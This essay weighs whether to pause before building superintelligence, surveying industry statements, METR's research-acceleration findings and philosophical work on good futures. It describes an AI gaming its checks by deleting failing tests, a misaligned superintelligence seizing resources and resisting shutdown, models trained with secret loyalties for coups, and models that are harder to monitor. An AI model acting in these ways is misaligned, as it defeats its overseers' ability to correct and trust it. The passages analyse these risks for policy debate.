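# Would advanced AI bring the best possible future? The case for a pause before building superintelligence

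## The choice between building now, building later and never building

Several of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that outdoes people at nearly all mental work. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) points out that DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded with this aim. Success could bring cures for most diseases and enormous wealth, but it could also bring human extinction, or a world in which ordinary people never again have a say in how it is run. Among those who take both prospects seriously, some would build such AI as soon as possible, others would first spend years making it safer, and others would never build it.

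### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled humans. A single system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and design its next product as well as the specialists who do those jobs today. Aguirre finds the usual phrase "human-level AI" too vague because it leaves open which humans and which tasks, and defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A chess program is intelligent in only one narrow field, while a chatbot that needs a person to check every step is general but not autonomous. The definition is useful in practice because developers can leave out one of the properties on purpose. Aguirre calls the result Tool AI and wants the world to build it instead of AGI.

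Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Such a system could, for example, get through decades of cancer research in a few months while running a hundred other research programmes just as well. Aguirre expects these systems to work hundreds of times faster than people and to be able to replace whole companies or governments, whereas AGI would replace individual workers.

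Many researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. The process would be under way if one model designed and trained the next without human help, and that model then did the same job faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that "we are not there yet" and that the process is not inevitable. By then, according to Scientific American, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its systems.

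Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks a system to make a faulty program pass its tests and the system deletes the tests, that is a small failure of alignment. Human control is broader. It is people's ability to understand, correct and stop AI systems, and to change the direction society takes. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argue in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. For example, if a cabinet follows an AI's advice but no minister can check its reasoning, the cabinet can no longer tell good advice from bad, even if the AI is not hostile.

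An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. A worldwide dictatorship whose AI police ensured that no one could ever overthrow it would qualify, even if it killed no one.

### Why the question is pressing in December 2026

Until recently, outsiders could judge AI's part in AI research only from what the companies chose to publish. Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, which is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute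 (the computing power used to make a model) does not explain this, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. A sceptic could fairly reply, however, that I would be careless to rely on the 1.9 figure.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the grounds for such doubt: the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Staff with access to the strongest internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, yet measured progress only doubled. Either they overrate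 the help or something other than staff time, such as computing power for experiments, limits the research. People still direct the work, but OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

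The people who run the AI laboratories are now asking for slower development. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Republic World, *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and President Trump disagreed with Amodei's call. On 30 November Amodei proposed legal speed limits, and OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. These appeals are some evidence that the executives are really worried, but a company near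 the front can also gain from rules that hold back its rivals. METR's data also show that Anthropic sped up in the same year that Amodei called for a slowdown.

### The options

Governments and companies could let developers build superintelligence as fast as they can. One reason to do so is that ageing and disease kill people every day whom superintelligence might save. Another is the fear that a hostile state will build it first.

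Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei supports this, and OpenAI's position is roughly the same, since the limits it proposes would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman add that they would rather never build superintelligence if it meant surrendering human control, but they think it imperative to keep making AI smarter.

A pause is a temporary stop to training or deploying AI above some level of capability, with a stated way to end it. A ban has no planned end, though it may include conditions for lifting it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) reports. Aguirre's plan is harder to classify. He would have governments cap the computing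 power used for AI, and would allow more powerful and independent systems only after science and government have caught up and humanity as a whole has decided to go ahead. Whether this is a long pause or a ban depends on whether anyone defines "caught up".

Most prominent writers who want to stop now also want superintelligence eventually, or at least leave room for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are about as pessimistic as anyone in the debate, expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies rush to build it. Yet they write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring AI about as quickly as possible before he concluded that alignment would not happen automatically. Both think the real choice is between rushing and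 taking the time to do the job properly, rather than between now and never. The wider public may be less keen on superintelligence. Aguirre cites overwhelming majorities who want slower development and do not want smarter-than-human AI that replaces them at all.

If the disagreement is mostly about timing, the potential benefits of superintelligence are an argument against a pause only when delay would cause a loss, either because people die in the meantime or because the pause never ends.

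### The argument for a pause

The case has six steps:

1. The best futures with superintelligence may be far better than today's world.
2. Many of its possible outcomes are worse than today's world.
3. Nobody could undo some of those outcomes.
4. Waiting can improve the odds.
5. Waiting costs less than the improvement is worth.
6. Governments and companies can make a pause hold.

Critics can reject any of these, and they end up in different places depending on which one they reject.

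Aguirre thinks Tool AI can transform medicine and speed up science. If he is right, superintelligence adds less than its supporters suppose, and a ban starts to look better than a pause. Yudkowsky and Soares also put hope in narrow AI, gene therapy and cancer vaccines, though they concede that smarter-than-human AI could get to the cures far faster. If the aim is a far better future, the choice between a pause and a ban depends on how much that extra speed and reach are worth.

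Even if many outcomes are bad, their combined probability can still be small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risk of ruin isn't fixed but depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and gives no reason to think Anthropic would notice in time if it were false. The objection seems logically fair to me, and it applies equally to anyone who asserts a high probability without an argument.

 

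Almost everyone accepts that extinction is permanent, but critics can deny that a bad start with superintelligence would lead to it. On their view, failures would start small, and people would notice and fix them, much as engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes. Learning by building would then be better than waiting. The main reason to doubt this is recursive self-improvement. *Pacing the Frontier* warns of a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. A pause could also cause permanent losses, because patients whom advanced AI might have saved could die during it, and a pause that turned into a ban could close off the best futures for good.

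Whether waiting improves the odds depends on what people do with the time. Safety researchers may need the most capable models to learn how such models fail, and Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. A pause could also create an overhang, a stock of hardware and algorithms that allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. If the odds would be no better in a decade than they are today, the choice would be roughly between building now and never building, and it would depend only on the size of the risk.

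Whether a pause is worthwhile depends partly on how much it reduces the risk and how much harm the delay does. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a year's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. In expected value, the pause is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than 50 times as bad as a year's delay (1 divided by 0.02). Critics can say that the cut would be smaller or the delay more harmful, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has likened launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that delay causes no additional deaths if superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". That reply works when catastrophe is close to certain, but at a risk of 5% a dying patient might reasonably prefer the gamble. Their objection that nobody has asked the sick or their families to consent to the gamble still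 matters at much lower levels of risk.

Amodei calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz takes this as an objection to a pause by America or Anthropic alone, and thinks the American lead makes even that more manageable than Amodei allows. The July statement concedes that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. Aguirre is more hopeful because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware, which gives governments a place to check and enforce limits. Both views can be right, since governments could use this control over hardware but nobody has yet built the tools to do so. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Anyone who would favour one has a reason to start building those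 tools. Opposing it means rejecting one of the earlier steps in the argument.

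## How good a future with advanced AI could be, and what human control adds

The case for a pause starts from the claim that the best futures with superintelligence may be far better than today's world. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the fullest description of such a future. He runs a company that sells AI, and he admits that talk of AI's benefits can come across as propaganda. The essay covers the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He assumes that everything goes right, including alignment.

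### Forecasts and hopes for the first decade

Amodei's main prediction is that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He reasons that more than half of all progress in biology arguably comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks a lack of ingenuity holds these discoveries back more than a lack of money or laboratory time, because the same few researchers tend to make them and many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If many more brilliant researchers could raise the rate of discovery tenfold, AI could too. He doesn't predict a larger increase because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments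 have to wait for the results of others.

He then lists what this compressed century might bring: prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, an end to most cancer, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness, and a lifespan of about 150 years. He concedes that he had no rigorous method for making the list, and some of it goes beyond what his argument supports. Death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year, and he thinks a cut of 95% or more is possible. But at 2% a year, a century of progress cuts the rate by only 87%, and a 95% cut takes almost 150 years. The lifespan figure is less well supported. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the trend, but the earlier gain came mostly from saving children, and slowing ageing is a different problem. It would also be impossible to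 confirm within ten years that people now lived to 150.

Amodei is less confident outside medicine. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He calls growth of 20% a year in the developing world a "dream scenario" that would take a great deal of work. Ten years of such growth would raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per person from about $2,000 to about $12,400. AI could also protect people from dangers unrelated to AI, through vaccines, better crops and cheaper ways to limit climate change.

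He does not expect the same help against war and dictatorship, because he sees no strong reason to think that AI favours peace or democracy. It can help either side in a conflict, and it makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He suggests ways people could support themselves once AI can do everything more cheaply, such as a universal basic income, but he does not predict what will happen.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) repeats that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, but he now counts from today rather than from the arrival of powerful AI. He evidently thinks powerful AI is close. He also asks the industry to slow down, so he can't think the benefits depend on going as fast as possible.

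### Life when nobody needs to work

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and ethically and make good use of it. He asks what would then be left for them to do, and whether they would want to live in such a world. Because he assumes this outcome, the book is not evidence that it is likely.

Bostrom thinks a culture of hobbies, art, sport and conversation could solve the problem of losing paid work. A harder problem is that people might have no practical reason to do anything. Two examples from *Deep Utopia*, cited in Hammerton's (2024) review, are tiny robots that could exercise your body while you slept and AI that could edit new skills into your brain without any study. Bostrom is still optimistic, because he thinks such lives could be full of beauty and pleasure, and AI could design challenges that people found absorbing. An article on the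 book in The Independent gives the example of climbing Everest, which nobody needs to do but people find meaningful anyway. Amodei similarly argues that hardly anyone is a world champion in ordinary life and few people mind.

According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in such a world could not do. Bostrom replies that it may be enough to love and appreciate the good. Hammerton finds this plausible but complains that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. This omission matters when comparing futures, because a life can be delightful and still lack something important.

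*A Solved World*, a review in Arena Magazine, calls it a fantasy that humans with their present bodies and desires would rule a solved universe, because anyone who lived to see such a world would want to change. If so, "human control" in the long run means control by humanity's altered descendants, who may want things that nobody alive today would recognise as good.

### Why a wonderful future might still be far from the best

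Amodei remarks that many different attempts to imagine a good world seem to lead to roughly the same place. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, argues that such a place may be a long way short of what is possible. The best feasible future, in their sense, is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It has a value of 1, and extinction has a value of 0. Gambles fix the values in between. A future is worth less than 0.5 if an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction would be better than having that future for certain. A near-best future is one with most of the value of the best. (The two philosophers reserve the term for futures worth at least 0.9, but their argument mostly concerns the lower bar of 0.5.)

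MacAskill illustrates the stakes with numbers close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, and that if it does, the future will have 10% of the best feasible value. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible, while leaving the risk unchanged, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk.

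The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. With a 95% chance of survival and 5% of the best value, it is 361 to 1. But more value is lost to poor quality than to catastrophe only when the chance of survival is higher than the expected quality. With survival at 5% and quality at 10%, catastrophe accounts for a loss of 0.095 and poor quality for only 0.045. MacAskill also doesn't conclude that people should work on quality first, since it is less clear how much such work can achieve. On his numbers, a pause that only removed the risk of catastrophe would gain 0.02. It could gain far more if people also used the time to avoid serious moral mistakes. He lists slowing the intelligence explosion among the ways to keep options open.

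Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live freely and at peace on an Earth whose natural environment has recovered. They then look for very damaging flaws that its inhabitants might never notice. If conscious experience is all that matters, lives of striving and achievement waste resources that could have supported far more bliss, but if knowledge and friendship matter too, a world of blissful "happiness machines" loses almost everything of value. The first settlers of other star systems might keep nearly all the resources that humanity will ever reach, or a liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. History gives some support to the worry, since for thousands of years most people lived in societies that practised slavery or subjugated women, and often even the victims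 did not see that this was wrong.

The damage is so large because the model multiplies the factors that make up a future's value. Suppose there are five independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future that beats three quarters of the alternatives scores 0.034, about 7% of the 0.48 scored by a future at the 99.9th percentile. One bad factor can ruin an otherwise excellent future. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of about 0.02.

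This result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If each of the five factors averaged 0.9, the product would average 0.59, and the typical future would be near-best. The factors also probably aren't independent, since a society that thinks carefully about one moral question is likely to think carefully about others. But no factor can fall below zero, so the model leaves out futures worse than extinction.

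### Whether the best futures are a small target

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument, which does not depend on the product model, is that surprisingly few moral views would count a wide range of futures as near-best.

On some views, value has no ceiling, and twice the resources allow twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so an ideal civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. The result is almost the same if there is a ceiling on the value of the whole universe. The universe is so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and over such a small range value still rises almost in proportion to resources.

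If a view puts a ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes, a common-sense utopia can count as near-best. Whether it does depends on how the view counts suffering. If the view adds up good and bad separately, a civilisation spread across 10²² stars could fall short of near-best because of one star system's worth of misery. If it subtracts the bad from the good first, many futures count as near-best, but this has a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out the good elsewhere, the future would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one utopian star system would make it near-best.

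This is a good reason to doubt that the best futures are easy to reach, but it has a drawback that the authors admit. Because they define value by gambles, they have to say that a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that look wonderful. They add that it might still be wrong to take such a gamble on other people's behalf. Many people will feel that the gamble is both wrong to take and worse than the guaranteed future. They have some reason to think that common-sense utopia already holds most of the value, even if they have no tidy theory to support that view.

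The percentages can also mislead. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value might be today's world without any pain, even though the figure makes it sound barren. The contributor also thinks it is coherent to want humanity and its values to continue more or less as they are. Someone who wants this can regard Amodei's future as close to the best and ignore the distant galaxies.

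### Whether people would reach it anyway

When people aim for an outcome, they often achieve it even if it would be unlikely by chance. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. People might reach the best futures in the same way if most of those with power came to hold the right moral view and wanted to act on it.

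Amodei thinks that simple intuitions about fairness and cooperation, followed to their conclusion, lead to democracy and the rule of law, and that AI would get humanity there sooner. The last few centuries seem to support him, since most countries have abolished slavery and most dictatorships now claim to be democracies. But his optimism is hard to reconcile with his own view that AI gives democracy no built-in advantage.

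Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the agreement will last. People with different ideas of a good life all want health and money because these help with almost any goal. Once technology lets each group pursue its own idea to the limit, they may want very different things. For instance, a life designed for pure bliss might leave a person with hardly any desires to satisfy. Outside pressure also explains some of the past agreement. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a divine revelation and the church gave up polygamy. People also judge moral progress by modern values, so history naturally seems to have been moving towards them. These points weaken the evidence for convergence, but they don't show that values will drift apart, since no society has yet spent centuries on moral questions with the help of superintelligent advisers.

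Bargaining requires less agreement on values. Suppose one group wants to turn the Earth into a nature reserve and another wants to fill distant galaxies with happy people. Each can have nearly everything it wants if it leaves the other alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that some agreement on values, followed by trade, is the most likely route to a near-best future, though only under the right conditions. Trade is impossible if one side most wants something the other cannot accept anywhere, and some environmentalists might feel that way about settling space. Bargaining also rewards threats, because a group can win concessions by threatening to create whatever the others most hate. A company or state that already holds all the power has no need to bargain.

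These arguments changed MacAskill's mind. In an earlier book he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, then settled on 5% to 10%. With an 80% chance of survival, using the 5% estimate would raise the ratio from 36:1 to 76:1. These ratios can't be precise because they rest on rough judgements, but they are large across his whole range.

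### What human control adds and what it costs

If serious moral mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice, the ability to correct them later is very valuable. In the example with six factors, raising the one bad score from 0.03 to 0.9 lifts the product from about 0.02 to 0.64. People can make that correction only if they still have the power to change course. MacAskill wants to reach a state he calls "viatopia", in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions thoughtfully and with many futures still open. He thinks this is a wiser aim than any particular utopia, because nobody today knows what the best future looks like.

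Control also limits how badly things can go for the people who have it. If they can stop an AI system, they can stop it from taking their land or food supply, whatever its goals are. But control gives no such protection to anyone who has no share in it. Humans have complete power over chickens and, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill, slaughter about 200 million of them a day. If chickens can suffer, this is a moral catastrophe that human control has not prevented.

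The best argument against insisting on human control for ever is that people may keep making the same mistakes, or that the first generation able to lock in its values may do so after barely thinking about them. AI systems might reason better about ethics than people do, and MacAskill accepts that a society run by AI could reach a near-best future if those systems found the right moral view and acted on it. He wants developers to give advanced AI good, reflective values as well as make it correctable.

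However, people who hand control to an AI now may never get it back, whereas people who keep it can still hand it over later, once they have good evidence that the AI deserves it. So uncertainty about an AI system's values is a reason to keep control for now. This reason is much weaker if those in charge are likely to use the time to lock in their own values.

It also matters who has control. Barten and Meindertsma, two campaigners for a pause, wrote in 2023 that what Sam Altman wants from a superintelligence may be completely different from what a textile worker in Bangladesh wants. They doubt that today's national political systems could control such an AI, and fear it would carry out the wishes of a handful of chief executives. A careless definition of human control would include a dictator with an obedient superintelligence, even though everyone else had lost all say in the future.

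Barten and Meindertsma add that good intentions wouldn't be enough. The people who built the first steam engines did not foresee climate change, and a superintelligence that carried out today's values everywhere at once could do far more unforeseen harm. Human control guards against this only if people move slowly enough to notice the harm before it becomes permanent.

### Aligned but beyond control

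OpenAI's statement of November 2026 gives little argument for its claim that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond control, but one is easy to supply. A perfectly aligned system would stop when people told it to, but to know when to stop it, they would have to judge its plans. If they could not follow its reasoning, they could only approve or refuse blindly, and after a long run of good results they would probably stop refusing. They would still have an off switch, but the AI would in practice be choosing the direction of society.

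Aguirre goes further and says that a superhuman general AI would be inherently uncontrollable. It might treat people well, but he thinks it would control the future either way.

A sceptic can answer that people control many things they don't understand. Patients decide on treatments without knowing any pharmacology, because they can get a second opinion, look at the doctor's record and sue if things go wrong. Similarly, AI systems from rival developers could check one another, and an aligned system could explain its plans in plain language. And an AI that perfectly shares people's aims would try to keep them in control if they want to be. This last point is hard to answer if alignment is perfect, but in practice alignment will fall short by some unknown amount, and people who can't follow an AI's reasoning can't easily tell an honest explanation from a merely persuasive one. Checks by rival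 AI systems help somewhat, unless the systems all share the same flaw.

OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, which is a small piece of evidence for its claim. The limits it proposes would rise with people's abilities, so teaching or enhancing people would allow smarter AI. The statement leaves society to decide how far AI can safely surpass people. Any such limit would require people to give up some good plans that were too hard for them to check.

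### Powerful tools instead of superintelligence

Aguirre wants to avoid the problem by building only Tool AI, which never combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. More capable tools would have to be more controllable. People could join several tools into a larger system and still oversee the whole. He expects such tools to improve medicine, science, education and democratic decisions. They would be disruptive too, but he thinks governments could manage the risks as they do with other powerful technologies.

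This leaves out what Amodei's medical forecast relies on. He describes a virtual biologist that designs and directs experiments and invents new methods, rather than a tool for analysing data. Such a system would need a good deal of autonomy, generality and intelligence at once. If tools only tripled the pace of research, 50 years of progress would take about 17 years instead of 5.

Some of Amodei's evidence supports Aguirre, though. Amodei cites AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts protein shapes, as proof that AI can outdo decades of human effort in biology. In his CRISPR example, scientists were slow to connect facts they already had, and a good research tool might have helped them do it sooner. We can still only guess how much slower progress would be if the world stuck to tools.

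Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how much better the best futures are than a merely wonderful one. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two invented options, and a world of AI tools looks more like the safer of them:

| | Safer option | Bolder option |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the best feasible future | 5% | 70% |
| Chance of common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% |
| Chance of extinction | 5% | 20% |
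| Chance of the worst feasible future | 0% | 10% |
| Expected value if good and bad both have a limit | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Expected value if neither has a limit | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Expected value if only good has a limit | 0.77 | −999 |

The last three rows follow from the paper's illustrative values. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 if good has a limit and 0.0001 if it has none. The worst feasible future is worth −1, or −10,000 if only good has a limit. With these values, the bolder option is better only on the view that neither good nor bad has a limit. People unsure which view is right get no clear answer, because plausible ways of combining the views lead to different choices.

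The comparison changes if the safer option is not permanent, and Aguirre leaves room for more powerful systems later. Building tools first and superintelligence later might lead to the same future with a smaller chance of extinction, so even someone who cares mainly about distant galaxies would have less reason to risk building superintelligence now. That person should still oppose a permanent ban.

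## The worse outcomes and how likely they are

Even someone who wants superintelligence eventually has to decide how much risk to accept by building it soon. That depends on what could go wrong, whether people could fix it afterwards, and how likely each failure is. Some failures would kill everyone, others would leave people alive but powerless, and at least one might still make life more pleasant than it is today.

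### Misaligned superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case for doom in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument starts with how developers train modern AI, using a process that adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well. Nobody writes the system's goals in code, and nobody can yet determine its goals from those numbers.

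Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. It favoured human ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar gave them energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, an AI may want something that good behaviour happens to get it during training. Once it is much smarter, it can get that thing without behaving well. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in their book that a system able to rewrite itself may not keep the goals it had in training, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

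Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power, and harder to reach if people can switch the system off or build a rival. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to take the resources people live on and stop them from interfering, even if it did not hate them. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would win, though they do not claim to know how, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to name the moves. Engineers usually get a second try after a failure, but they would not get one here because the first serious failure would kill the people who might have learned from it.

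Critics want more detail, and Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Nobody can safely test the final prediction, but researchers can test the earlier steps, for example by checking whether models keep to their intended goals in situations unlike their training. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that he could easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking someone into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, thinks such a project would probably fail, because one wrong temperature or step out of order ruins the work. His point is a good one about today's models but weaker against a system that by definition outdoes the best virologists,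 although even that system would have to wait for cells to grow.

The weakest step in the book's argument is the one from a somewhat wrong goal to the death of everyone. The Earth is a tiny share of the resources a superintelligence could reach, so even slight concern for people might lead it to spare them, and training on human writing could plausibly produce that much concern. If spared, people would live rather like animals in a nature reserve. This would still be an existential catastrophe, because they could recover their power only if the AI let them.

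### Gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control without any AI rebelling. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often true of governments that rely on oil revenue. These losses reinforce each other, because people with less income have less political influence, and so less chance of passing laws to protect their income.

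Alignment alone does not prevent this, because every system involved may be doing exactly what its owner wants. David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, thinks the process has already begun. "We are handing over more and more power to it," he says in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

Voters could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, and aligned AI systems could warn them and help them organise. This would work best early, while people can still strike, refuse to fight or vote a government out. Each year of dependence weakens those threats, and people may not notice when it becomes too late to act.

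### Seizure of power by a small group

Would-be dictators have always needed many people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak plans or work slowly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could remove this check by doing those people's jobs. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at a developer could train a secret loyalty into models that governments later adopt. Or a few people could keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

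Better alignment does not prevent this kind of coup and may make it easier, because the plotters need AI that reliably does what they intend. Such a coup could also be much harder to undo than earlier ones. Past dictatorships fell when the ruler died, his allies split or the army changed sides, but AI police would not change sides and could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death. The main protections, which have to be in place before anyone attempts a coup, are to give several groups access to the best AI, to let outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, and to stop military AI from obeying illegal orders.

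### War and mass-casualty attacks

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined nuclear war and engineered disease in a 2025 report. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), RAND concluded that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards. That could change if governments let AI take part in launch decisions or if an AI gained unauthorized access to the systems. RAND was more worried about pathogens and thought AI could transform their design, but it expected that people would still plan and carry out any attack.

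Anthropic reported a recent example of the danger in September 2026, when it said it had blocked a request for help with research that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Such work can also serve vaccine research, so a company cannot simply refuse everything that looks dangerous.

Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, says in Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* that he worries far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI escaping. He may be right about present dangers, but the comparison leaves out the possibility that an AI helps someone make the virus. Even then, killing everyone is much harder than killing a billion people. Survivors could probably rebuild, although nobody knows how much of today's freedom and knowledge they would keep.

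### Lock-in of mediocre values and suffering on a vast scale

The first people with superintelligence may be able to make their values permanent, for example by having AI systems enforce a constitution that nobody can amend. Even if these people mean well, they could lock in one of the unnoticed moral mistakes that MacAskill worries about.

Suffering on a vast scale depends on whether digital minds can suffer, which nobody knows. If they can, developers could copy them by the billion and put them to work for profit, much as farmers raise chickens. A sadistic ruler could also create suffering for its own sake, and an AI could use the threat of it against a rival. Whoever was in charge could stop the suffering, but might not care to. People who hold suffering-focused ethics give this outcome far more weight than its probability alone would suggest.

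### Ranking the outcomes

The table ranks these outcomes from worst to least bad by comparing each with a world that never builds superintelligence. The order is a judgement, and people with other values will rank the outcomes differently.

| Outcome | Compared with a world without superintelligence | Could people reverse it? | Could it happen without superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering on a vast scale | Far worse, and possibly worse than extinction | Only if those in charge wanted to | Perhaps, on a smaller scale |
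| Misaligned AI kills everyone | Far worse | No | Very unlikely |
| Permanent rule by a small group | Far worse for nearly everyone | Probably not | Yes, AGI might be enough |
| Gradual loss of influence | Worse, though people might live comfortably for a time | Early on, but not later | Yes |
| War or pandemic with survivors | Much worse for decades | Mostly, though the dead stay dead | Yes |
| Lock-in of mediocre values | Possibly better than today's world | No | Perhaps |

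War ranks low in the table because survivors could recover from it, yet it could kill far more people than a dictatorship. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now would rank it higher. The rank of dictatorship is also uncertain, because a mild one would be better than extinction but a cruel, permanent one might not be.

The importance of an outcome depends on its probability as well as its severity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the expected loss equals the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. So a 10% chance of a war that destroys a fifth of the future's value has the same expected loss as a 2% chance of extinction. The formula doesn't determine how much the future is worth.

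The last column of the table is a problem for supporters of a pause, because if a pause stopped only superintelligence, a government could still use AGI to take permanent power and companies could still use it to replace most workers. A pause should therefore be judged by how much danger superintelligence would add to a world that already has dictators, nuclear weapons and fairly capable AI. Mediocre lock-in is a good reason to wait until people have thought harder about their values, but a poor reason never to build superintelligence, since it might be better than today's world.

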